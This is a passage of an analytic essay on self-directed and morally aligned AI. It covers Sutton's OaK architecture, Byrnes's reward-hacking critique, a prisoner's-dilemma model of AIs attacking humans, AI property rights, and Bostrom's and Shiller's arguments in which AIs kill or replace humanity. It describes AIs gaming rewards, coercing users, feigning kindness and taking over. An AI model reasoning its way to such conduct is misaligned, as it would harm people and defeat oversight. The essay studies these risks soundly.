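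The comparison with children leaves out some of what makes raising children safe. Children start out weak and grow up slowly among adults who are about as strong as the children will ever be. If they become violent, the police can arrest them, which is a sort of off-switch. A successor AI might become stronger than every army within a few years, so its makers have more reason to worry than parents do.

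Sutton's answer about extinction also seems hard to reconcile with what he told Patel about voluntary change. Perhaps he thinks consent matters except when the future of the universe is at stake. But then somebody has to judge whether humans are holding the universe back, and an AI might judge that by its own standards. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips, for example, would always conclude that they are.

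The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doesn't think that Sutton wants humans to die. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he suggests that Sutton sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible at the risk of extinction, or having a global dictatorship ban it forever. Someone who believed this could accept the risk while still thinking extinction would be bad. Byrnes thinks people have a third option, which is to try to build a superintelligence that wants to treat them well.

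### How OaK invents its own problems

Sutton's technical proposal is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". It builds on a standard agent, which he described to Patel as having four parts. A policy picks the agent's actions. A value function predicts how much reward the agent will get. Perception turns raw sensations into a description of the current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action would lead to.

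OaK adds a way for the agent to set itself problems. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave at a large AI conference in 2025, lists five steps, which the agent would repeat for as long as it runs:

1. It constructs a new feature, meaning some aspect of its situation that it can track. A baby's features might include "the toy is rattling".
2. It poses a subproblem based on that feature, such as how to make the toy rattle again.
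3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as shaking the toy until it makes a noise.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what happens when it uses that option.
5. It plans with the model. An adult who plans a trip thinks "take a taxi, then fly to Edmonton" and ignores the thousands of muscle movements involved.

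The options then give the agent new experiences, from which it can construct more abstract features and start again. Sutton himself used the example of the baby in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he showed a video of one moving from toy to toy, as The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reported. He argued that the world is too big for any designer to build in all the problems a mind might need to set itself.

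How the agent decides what counts as solving a subproblem matters most for safety. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a small world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field lies between the start and the doorway, and each step in it gives a reward of −1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the final reward by 0.99, so the best route, which goes around the field, is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

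The doorway is an obvious thing to practice reaching. But if the subproblem is only to get there quickly, the agent learns to go straight through the field where it loses reward. Sutton and colleagues instead had the agent keep counting the main reward while it worked on the subproblem, and it learned to go around the field. That option made planning much faster, while the option of going through the field made planning slower than having no options at all.

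In their version, an agent that stops in state s while pursuing feature i gets credit for

z(s) = v(s) + (b − w) · x(s)

where v(s) is the main reward it expects from there on, x(s) is how strongly the feature is present, w is the weight the agent currently gives that feature, and b is one of the highest weights it has ever given it. Suppose the feature is having food, with a weight of 0.2 after lunch and 0.9 when the agent is starving. The agent then gets a bonus of 0.7 for finding food after lunch, and so learns how to find it before it needs to. The researchers saw no use in subproblems about features whose weight never changes.

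An agent like this invents goals of its own, but it always cares about its main reward while pursuing them. If that reward includes a heavy penalty for hurting people, the penalty also applies when the agent pursues the goals it invents. If the reward doesn't take people into account, those goals probably won't either.

No one has yet built a full-scale OaK agent. The blogger galtay, who attended a 2025 talk on OaK, reported that Sutton graded his own progress on each step and had lots of ideas but no specific proposal for one of them. At MIT, Sutton named two unsolved problems: getting networks to learn new things without forgetting old ones, and finding a good way for agents to build new features out of existing ones.

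### Where OaK's final goal comes from

None of the five steps produces the main reward. In the formal setup of Sutton and colleagues, the environment sends the agent a reward after each action, and the agent has to get as much reward as possible. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing a signal that the agent *receives*. When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general AI, Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary." It could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He thought there should also be some reward for understanding the world better.

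Sutton said at MIT that an intelligent agent must be able to tell itself that it is doing well. He seems to mean that it needs a value function, not that it sets its own standards. For example, when a chess program captures a piece, it raises its estimate of its chance of winning and learns from that increase without waiting for the end of the game. The program makes the estimate itself, but someone else gave it the goal of winning.

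OaK therefore gives an AI its own goals in only some of the ways people might want. The agent learns what to value along the way and keeps inventing new problems to solve, but those problems serve a final goal it did not invent.

A defender of self-directed AI could reply that humans didn't choose their rewards either. Evolution gave people pleasure and pain, and they still regard their ambitions as their own. This reply is reasonable, but it undercuts one of the main objections to alignment, which is that it takes away an AI's freedom. If an AI can be free even though its reward came from outside it, then developers can choose that reward carefully without making the AI less free. A developer who doesn't choose the reward leaves it to accident or to whoever sets up the next training run.

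Sutton himself has helped sketch a way to let users choose an AI's goals. He and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, wrote a 2025 chapter called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Byrnes quotes at length. They suggest basing rewards on things people can measure, such as profits, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would combine these according to what the user wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the network would adjust the mixture if the user seemed unhappy. In that passage, Silver and Sutton aim for an AI that users can steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours". That is much closer to intent alignment than to AI citizenship, although Sutton did say in Toronto that some AIs should remain tools.

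Byrnes doubts that the plan would work. An AI rewarded for its user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever by threatening to kill them. An AI rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's approval to the reward would give the AI a reason to get that approval by force. Adjusting the mix of rewards doesn't help if every possible mix is dangerous, and Byrnes compares the whole range to a "snake pit".

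He also points out, as Turner does, that an agent may not end up wanting its reward. Taking an addictive drug would be highly rewarding, but many people refuse to try one because they foresee what it would do to them. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, changing their own rewards to fit their values. The person would see this as admirable self-control, but someone who had designed that person's rewards to produce a particular behavior would see it as a serious failure. An OaK agent could depart from its reward in the same way, and then neither its designers nor the agent itself would have chosen its final goal.

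Byrnes concludes that unless someone invents new techniques, a powerful agent of this kind would almost certainly be callous and only pretend to be kind. He may be overconfident, since no such agent exists and much could change before one does. But his individual examples are plausible, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has already done something similar with the markers its developers used.

### What Oak Lab is building

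In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company's website describes algorithms that learn from experience in real time without storing or replaying data. Oak Lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that can learn and plan on 20 watts of power, about as much as a human brain uses.

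Oak Lab's work so far is a long way from citizenship for machines. Its first research post is about telling useful signals from noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that standard training methods attribute each error to all of a network's parameters, and so learn a lot of noise. Sutton and Javed's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals predict something and gives credit only to those.

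*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has the founders' fullest account of their plans. Every connection in the network would have its own learning speed, so that a new lesson changes a few connections quickly and the rest very little. The network would also keep adding new units with random settings, because ordinary training uses up its initial variety. Sutton said that if everything went right, the company would have "true intelligence". When a host asked if humans would then become irrelevant, Sutton said he didn't think so at all and expected the world to become more interesting for them.

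Oak Lab's founders did not say what final reward the trillion-parameter agent would have. The uses they mentioned, such as a drone that navigates by echolocation or an assistant that learns what its owner wants, were tasks people would set. The lab seems to be building a mind that could pursue almost any goal and leaving the choice of goal for later.

### Peace without shared goals

Sutton answers the worry that somebody will choose badly by arguing that AIs and humans don't need to share goals to get along. In a 2025 lecture in Singapore, he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralized control, and that such control stifles cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world" (NUS, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he compared pauses, safety requirements and limits on computing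 power to government controls on people, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of another talk, Sutton instead recommends "decentralized cooperation" for both people and AIs.

He doesn't assume that AIs would be naturally kind. In Singapore he said that an AI that grows up where cooperation isn't rational will not cooperate, and that people should therefore change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs. This is a reasonable thought, because strangers with opposed religions and politics do business every day. But their peace rests on at least three conditions:

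- No party is strong enough to beat the rest at an acceptable cost.
- Each party gains more by trading with the others than by robbing them.
- Courts, police and reputations punish the ones who cheat, and the strong can't simply ignore them.

Sutton and Javed have a reason to expect many AIs of similar power. They told Sequoia that the world is too big for any one mind to learn, so there will be many minds that know different things, and that two minds of equal complexity can't fully model each other. This might stop any single AI from dominating the others. But humans would be at a disadvantage, because a much larger mind might model a person quite well while the person couldn't model it.

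Humans have wiped out many species, including the dodo and the great auk, even though they rarely did it out of a desire to dominate. These extinctions contradict the reassurance that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered at the Toronto event, where he said there were virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones.

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write ten reports in the time it would need to grow a ton of grain, while a farmer can write only one in the time he would need to grow a ton. If the farmer sells the AI a ton of grain for five reports, he gets five reports instead of the one he could have written himself, and the AI gets the grain in half the time it would have needed to grow it. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it doesn't disappear just because the AI gets faster.

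But comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade. Once good land is scarce, an AI that could get ten tons of grain from a field where the farmer gets one would rather have the field than buy the farmer's grain. It has a selfish reason to pay for the field only if stealing it would leave the AI worse off. Byrnes makes the same point with the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had.

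How much an AI would lose by stealing from humans depends on the institutions. AIs might defend everyone's property for a while, including that of humans, because an AI that helps to rob humans could be the weakest party left afterwards and be robbed next. But AIs could also respect one another's property and agree that human property doesn't count, much as the colonial powers had courts and strong property laws at home and saw no contradiction in seizing land abroad. And if AIs came to run the police and the armies, humans would depend on those AIs to enforce the law against the others.

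### Property and contracts for AI

Sutton didn't say in Singapore which changes to the world would make cooperation rational. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a specific proposal in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the human payoff first:

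| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, attacking means permanently destroying or disempowering the other side. For humans, this might mean shutting the AI down for good or rewriting its goals. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI's payoffs are the same, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

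An AI has so little reason to choose peace here partly because the law gives it almost nothing to lose. It can't own anything, and nobody is legally bound to keep a promise to it. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. A chess-playing AI that needed more computing power could then earn money and rent some instead of breaking into other people's machines.

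They expect these rights to allow a long series of small trades that benefit both sides. Because each trade is small, neither side has to trust the other with much at first, and anyone who cheats gains little and loses the later trades. Suppose trade is worth an extra 0.3 a year to each side, and each values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's. All the future trade is then worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, which raises the payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 6, more than the 5 that either side could get by attacking a peaceful partner.

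In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving AIs a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many animals have, would do little on its own for human safety. Such a right creates no future gains that war would destroy.

War is still possible even with the gains from trade. A side that expects an attack does better to fight, since it gets 1 by fighting and 0 by keeping the peace. With these numbers, keeping the peace makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The rights therefore need to be credible, because an AI that thinks a future parliament will confiscate its savings has little reason to care about them. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says there is hardly any other formal work on games between humans and very capable AIs, so people should treat these results as a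 first attempt.

The proposal's serious weakness is that it works only while humans have something to sell. If AIs come to do almost everything better and more cheaply, the yearly gain to the AI might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. Future trade would then be worth only 0.5 to the AI, making peace worth 3.5, less than the 5 it would get by attacking. Comparative advantage guarantees that some profitable trade remains, but the profit may be small. It may not even cover the cost of keeping a human alive, just as workhorses stopped being worth their keep once farmers had tractors.

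Humans could live on what they own instead of what they make, for example by renting land to AIs. But this again raises the question of why a much stronger AI would keep paying rent. Letting AIs own property may make that question more urgent, since an AI that can save and invest will eventually be richer and harder to defeat. In the takeover model, trade makes coexistence more attractive, but savings raise the AI's chance of winning a fight.

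The peace could also collapse early. If both sides knew that the AI would stop needing humans in 2040, humans would have a reason to attack in 2039, while they still could. The AI, foreseeing this, would have a reason to attack in 2038, and so on back to the present. Nobody will know the date so precisely, which lowers the risk, but humans who thought it was close might still become very nervous.

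Rights for AIs could still be well worth having, because they might keep the peace while humans and AIs are roughly equal in power. People could use that time to learn what AIs want and how to influence it. Once AIs were more powerful, human safety would depend on whether they cared about people enough to let them keep their lives and property without having to. An AI that chose or invented all of its goals might come to care that much, but its makers would have no particular reason to expect it.

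## AI aligned to impartial morality instead of to humans

Developers who don't want to leave an AI's concern for people to chance could choose its values themselves. They could align it with humans, but humans have a poor moral record. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recalled that medieval Europeans thought it respectable to watch a torturer kill a political prisoner, and that the American South still practiced slavery 150 years before the book. An AI aligned with either society would have helped continue these practices. People today may be making equally bad mistakes, so some would rather have an AI that does what is actually right.

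Aligning an AI might itself be a moral mistake. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) imagine Emma, a detailed computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers trick her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world, and when she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. If Emma is a moral patient, this is a terrible way to treat her. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, but not that people should create wholly unaligned ones instead. Their argument doesn't favor aligning AI to morality over aligning it to humans, though, because developers would need much the same tricks and erasures to find out whether Emma had become good.

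### Three ways to build a moral AI

Developers could pick a moral theory and build it into an AI. Suppose they chose hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. They would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain are twice as good as one, whether pleasures can cancel out pains, and how much a tiny chance of enormous pleasure is worth. Bostrom thought that a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic. If there were ten such questions and the developers had an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of getting them all right. They may also have started with the wrong theory, because no moral theory has the support of most philosophers, which Bostrom pointed out means that most philosophers must be wrong.

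They could instead tell the AI to find out what is right and then do it. This AI could correct its mistakes, because it would drop any theory it discovered to be false. But its developers wouldn't know in advance what it would do.

They could instead have the AI give equal weight to the interests of all moral patients. This would leave open many moral questions the AI would need to answer, such as what it may do to one person for the sake of others. Two surgeons who care equally about all their patients could still disagree about whether to kill one of them to give his organs to five others.

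Equal weight could also leave humans with very little. If there were 8 trillion digital minds, 8 billion humans would make up about 0.1 percent of the population. An AI that gave everyone an equal share of the Earth would take nearly all of it away from humans, although it wouldn't have to kill any of them.

### Bostrom's moral AIs

Bostrom compared an AI that finds out what is right with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, for a superintelligence that carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where these improved wishes mostly agreed. It would still be aligned with humans, but with wiser versions of them. Bostrom worried that if the AI consulted only humans and needed broad agreement, an ungenerous minority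 could stop it from protecting animals or digital minds.

Bostrom's "moral rightness" proposal leaves human wishes out. The AI would aim to do what is morally right and use its superior intelligence to work out what that is. Developers wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to include or how much agreement to require. If moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, turns out to be false, Bostrom suggested that the AI could shut itself down or follow humanity's improved wishes instead. Katja Grace wrote in her online reading group guide *Superintelligence 24* (2015) that if moral realism is true, the moral rightness AI is better than Yudkowsky's, "though may be terrible for us".

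Grace also suspected that developers don't have to choose between the two. If people care about objective morality, an AI that follows their improved wishes will investigate it for them. But if the AI discovered that morality required something people would refuse even after long reflection, Yudkowsky's AI would respect their refusal, while the moral rightness AI would do it anyway.

Bostrom acknowledged that an AI built to do what is morally right could kill everyone. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, a superintelligence that knew this might, without malfunctioning, convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains, even simulated ones, aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

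He also described a less demanding version, the "moral permissibility" proposal. This AI would rule out everything morally wrong and then follow humanity's improved wishes in choosing among the remaining actions. It would shut down if moral realism were false, or if people had acted wrongly by creating it. If morality consists of a few rules against things like killing and stealing, the AI could do most of what people want. But if it is always wrong to do less than the best, those wishes may have no options left to decide between. If hedonism is true and requires maximizing pleasure, this AI would make hedonium too.

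### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom thought a small concession would be enough to save humanity. The AI could set aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and still have a hundred billion galaxies to turn into hedonium. He was inclined to prefer this outcome, and thought someone could prefer it while "placing great weight on morality". But if hedonism is true, neither of his proposals would lead the AI to set aside the Milky Way. Developers would have to add that as an exception, even though it would be morally wrong for the AI to follow it.

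In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) objected that the other galaxies are irrelevant because they would be full of hedonium either way. The decision affects only the Milky Way, which might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings if it is kept as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if it is not. To a hedonist, choosing the preserve would be far worse than all the crimes in history combined. Häggström compared Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

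Häggström is right that the size of the universe doesn't make the loss any smaller. But a woman who gives 90 percent of her income to charity clearly places great weight on morality, even if the last 10 percent would have saved more lives. Häggström was judging the decision, while Bostrom may have been judging the person who makes it. Häggström admitted that he too would prefer to keep the preserve. If even people who accept the arithmetic don't want to follow it, that may be a reason to doubt hedonism.

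Bostrom also argued on practical grounds that few people would agree to an AI that might kill them for the greater good, so a slightly worse proposal that they would accept could do more good than a perfect one that they would block.

A preserve would not protect humans if the AI thought their lives were bad. In another of Häggström's scenarios, the AI discovers that hedonism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. Evolution might have deluded people who say they are mostly happy. The best possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the AI would try to reach it by killing every sentient being. It would want to kill the humans in the Milky Way even if it had no use for the space.

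### Shiller's argument for replacement

Bostrom treated the end of humanity as a cost of a certain kind of moral AI. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that humans should choose it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that are like human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
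2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty and physical decline.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans, and would use resources more efficiently.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.
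6. Nothing valuable about humans is both irreplaceable and important enough to outweigh all this.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He rules out force and suicide. He describes replacement as "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", though he doesn't call it an obligation and thinks people may have a right to choose biological children.

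The premise about consciousness is an obvious one to dispute. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a different proposal for artificial successors, asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they gained encyclopedic knowledge or learned to play the piano brilliantly. Few would, and a planet of unconscious machines making scientific discoveries might be worth as little as those years. Shiller grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt that people could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious. But he warns his critics against relying on this doubt, because better science might remove it.

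Suppose artificial lives would be twice as good as human lives if they were conscious, and worthless if they weren't. Replacing humans would then have a higher expected value only if the chance of consciousness was above 50 percent. If artificial lives would be ten times as good, the threshold would be 10 percent. Even then, a careful person might wait for better evidence, because humans could still be replaced later, but their extinction couldn't be reversed.

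Shiller's confidence that developers could leave out human vices looks optimistic today. If Byrnes is right that known methods would produce callous agents that only pretend to be kind, people could step aside for beings much worse than themselves. Shiller considers a different objection, that limitations and struggle make lives deeper and more valuable. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer or teaches children to be bad with money so that they will value financial stability more. Designers could include any flaws that improve a life.

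Shiller's moral argument depends mainly on the principle about future generations. He starts from the common view that it is wrong to wreck the climate for a small economic gain. The people who will suffer from a ruined climate may owe their existence to the decisions that ruined it, since other decisions would have led different couples to meet and have children. So those decisions don't make anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the decisions are still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because they lead to worse lives overall. And if people have a reason to avoid worse lives overall, it is hard to see why they wouldn't also have a reason to bring about better ones.

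Someone could reject the conclusion by holding that we owe future generations very little, a view Shiller calls interesting but extreme. A more moderate critic could accept a duty to give future people good lives but deny that they must be the best lives possible. Many parents think this way. They would avoid passing on a terrible disease, but they don't feel obliged to use a stranger's embryo just because it would probably grow into a happier child.

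Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children. But a couple who had hoped for grandchildren might feel they were giving up a great deal. Shiller also allows people to keep having natural children, so his plan might never reach its goal. The people who most wanted children would have them, and humanity might shrink without disappearing.

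His last premise is that humans are replaceable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should prevent their extinction. A defender of replacement could argue that artificial minds would have all of these traits too, but that wouldn't show that humans are replaceable. A healthier baby would have everything that makes a newborn valuable, yet nobody would let parents swap their child for one.

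Shiller also considers the argument that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. He thinks designers could create far more variety among artificial minds, and that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the species. These communities would resemble Bostrom's preserve, but almost everyone who might have lived in Bostrom's would never be born.

An AI that accepted all of Shiller's paper, including its ban on force, wouldn't be hostile to humans. It might try to persuade them to have fewer children, but it would have to give up if they said no. His principle about future generations doesn't guarantee this restraint alone. It applies when the sacrifice by existing people is comparatively small, and eight billion deaths might look small compared with happy lives for trillions of beings over billions of years. An AI that learned the principle without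 the ban might conclude that it should kill everyone.

### One billionth of the universe

An AI might follow total hedonism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. This theory gives a lot of weight to people who don't exist. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) mentions that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. An AI that followed total hedonism might regard the missing people as an enormous loss.

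Suppose the AI controls a billion units of resources, and keeping humanity alive takes one of them. That unit produces 1 point of happiness a year if humans use it and 1,000 if digital minds do. The AI compares two totals:

- Leave humans alone: 999,999,999 × 1,000 + 1 = 999,999,999,001 points a year.
- Take their resources: 1,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000,000 points a year.

Taking the resources increases the total by 999 points a year, or about one part in a billion. A human ruler might not bother, but a strict maximizer always chooses the larger total, however small the difference. The 999 points already account for the happiness humans would lose, which is the 1 point in the first total. If killing everyone also caused 10,000 points of suffering, the gain would make up for it in about ten years.

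The AI might still hold back out of caution. If attacking humans had more than about a one in a billion chance of destroying everything the AI had built, the expected loss would be greater than the gain. Even feeble humans might therefore be safe from a maximizer that ruled most of the universe, as long as they were slightly dangerous to it. But they would have to stay that way forever, and the AI would keep looking for safer ways to get rid of them.

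Another AI that cared about people and had resources of its own could also offer the maximizer one unit to leave them in peace. The maximizer would then gain 1,000 points a year, one more than by killing everyone, and with less trouble. This works only if someone else has something to offer and the maximizer can't simply take it.

### Rights, limits and doubt

Developers could give the AI a rule against killing that no amount of happiness can override. The AI would then try to maximize total happiness without killing anyone. But this rule alone wouldn't stop it from buying up all the food or moving everyone to a barren island. To rule these out, the AI would also need to respect property and freedom.

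Such rules assume a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Shiller finds the distinction between doing and allowing "highly suspect", and an AI that agreed with him might see no reason to treat its own killings as special. If its goal were to minimize killing by anyone, it might even lock people up to stop them from murdering each other. Many people who believe in rights also think that a large enough benefit can override them. If killing becomes permissible when the benefit is a million times the loss, people are safe in the example, where the benefit is about a thousand times the loss, but they wouldn't be if digital minds used resources ten million times as efficiently as humans.

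Limiting how good an outcome can be might also help, but only if something besides happiness counts in humans' favor, such as the survival of humanity. Suppose the value of H points of happiness is H/(H + 1,000,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Taking humanity's resources would increase this value by only about a trillionth, but a strict maximizer that counted only happiness would still do it. Giving humanity's survival any weight greater than a trillionth would be enough to prevent this, whereas on the original scale survival would have to be worth more than 999 points a year. This assumes that happiness really has diminishing value, so that the trillionth happy person matters less than the first, which seems unfair to many utilitarians.

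Or the AI might have doubts about hedonism. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that hedonism is true and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that killing everyone would be gravely wrong. Let c be this small chance and let W be how bad the killing would be if it were wrong, as a fraction of all the happiness the AI could ever produce. Since it stands to gain about a billionth of that happiness, it will leave humans alone if

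c × W > (1 − c) × one billionth

If c is 0.001, W only has to be slightly less than a millionth. Someone who thinks killing eight billion people is among the worst things anyone could do would probably put W much higher.

No one knows how to measure a violation of rights in units of happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two options. The cautious one has a 90 percent chance of a future like today's world without its worst problems, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future, and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The risky one has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction, and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. They tried three methods of putting rival moral theories on a common scale. One strongly favored the cautious option, another slightly favored it, and the third strongly favored the risky one. An AI's uncertainty about morality could therefore protect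 people or endanger them, depending on which method it uses, and philosophers disagree about which to use.

The AI's doubts would also have to last, unless it resolved them by concluding that killing is gravely wrong. A moral rightness AI is supposed to investigate morality, and it might become more certain as it learned more. If its credence that killing is gravely wrong fell from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the remaining doubt would deter it only if the wrong were a thousand times as bad as losing all the happiness the AI could ever produce.

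### Would a superintelligence find the moral truth?

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover what is right and act on it, whatever its developers wanted. This would contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Häggström guessed that they are probably wrong but didn't think anyone could rule the possibility out.

The hope requires that a moral truth exists, that the AI finds it, and that finding it changes what the AI wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a similar hope about society as a whole, including one run by AI systems. They ask whether most of those with power would come to understand what makes the future good and become motivated to pursue it.

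MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even small differences between people's final goals could matter a great deal once a superintelligence helps people pursue them. Nearly everyone thinks that health, prosperity and freedom are good, which is a reason for optimism. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different final goals can agree about them for now. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible would both cure malaria. With a superintelligence, the first might fill the galaxy with undifferentiated bliss, which the second might regard as almost worthless.

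Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of civil rights and democracy, is another reason for hope, though it may not show that education or reason was pushing people toward the truth. People judge the past by present values, so the past naturally seems to have been heading toward the present. Progress also came partly because oppressed groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't organize as those groups did.

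A superintelligence might do better at moral philosophy than humans have. Bostrom compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will probably become better than any human at ethical reasoning, and that it could correct factual and logical errors, but they doubt that everybody would follow its advice. For example, a man would still buy his wife a birthday present even if he suspected that, after years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead.

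Greater wealth could make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is around 6 percent of the $800 billion or so that their wealth would earn each year at a 5 percent return.

Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may well seem alien to people. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong automatically makes a person less willing to do it. If they are right, people who like their present lives might avoid learning the truth. If instead someone can believe an act is wrong and not care, as other philosophers think, people might learn the truth and ignore it. If realism is false, there is no single moral truth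 for everyone to find. MacAskill has nonetheless become more optimistic. He used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1 percent of its potential value on average, and he now says 5 to 10 percent.

Most of these obstacles concern human motivation, and developers could try to avoid them by training an AI to want to do what is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two versions of this desire. Alice might want to help the poor and also believe that this is best. She is motivated to do good *de re* if she would go on helping them after learning that something else was better, and *de dicto* if she would switch to the better thing, whatever it was. The moral rightness AI has *de dicto* motivation.

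That is an advantage for discovering moral truth, but it could be a serious drawback for human safety. An AI that simply cared about people would be reluctant to kill them even if it met a brilliant argument that it should. The moral rightness AI would kill them if the argument convinced it, and a mistaken argument might convince it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If a superintelligence announced that humanity had to die, its reasons might be equally hard for people to follow, and they might be unable to tell whether those reasons were correct.

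The hope that intelligence leads to morality is reassuring only to people who also expect the true morality to protect humans. If total hedonism is true, an AI that discovers this is more dangerous to humans than one that still believes in human rights.

### If there is no moral truth

Bostrom's fallback for an AI told to do what is right is to have it shut down or follow human wishes if it becomes confident enough that there are no moral facts. An AI that was 99 percent sure might not be confident enough to trigger the fallback. It could reason that if nothing matters, nothing it does is a mistake, so it should act on the remaining 1 percent chance that moral facts exist. If it thought hedonism was the most likely theory in that case, it might behave just like a convinced hedonist. Developers would therefore need to set the fallback's confidence threshold very carefully.

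If morality is instead a matter of what someone would want after ideal reflection, the AI would need to know whose reflection counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that different people would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and no fact would settle it. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much to trust their initial intuitions and how far to let their values drift. Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that, after reflection, they would also want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

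If morality depends on what someone would value after reflection, aligning an AI with morality is much closer to aligning it with particular people than supporters of this approach intend. If the AI uses humanity's ideals, this is roughly Yudkowsky's proposal. If it uses its developers' ideals, the developers have given themselves a great deal of power while appearing neutral. If it uses its own ideals, it is a self-directed AI.

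### When an impartial AI would be hostile

Impartiality doesn't license killing humans, because humans are moral patients too. An impartial AI can't count a human's death as more important than the death of a similar digital mind, but it can't count it as less important either. To conclude that it should kill people for their resources, an AI that works as intended needs further beliefs:

- It may kill some beings to benefit others, without their consent, if the benefits are large enough.
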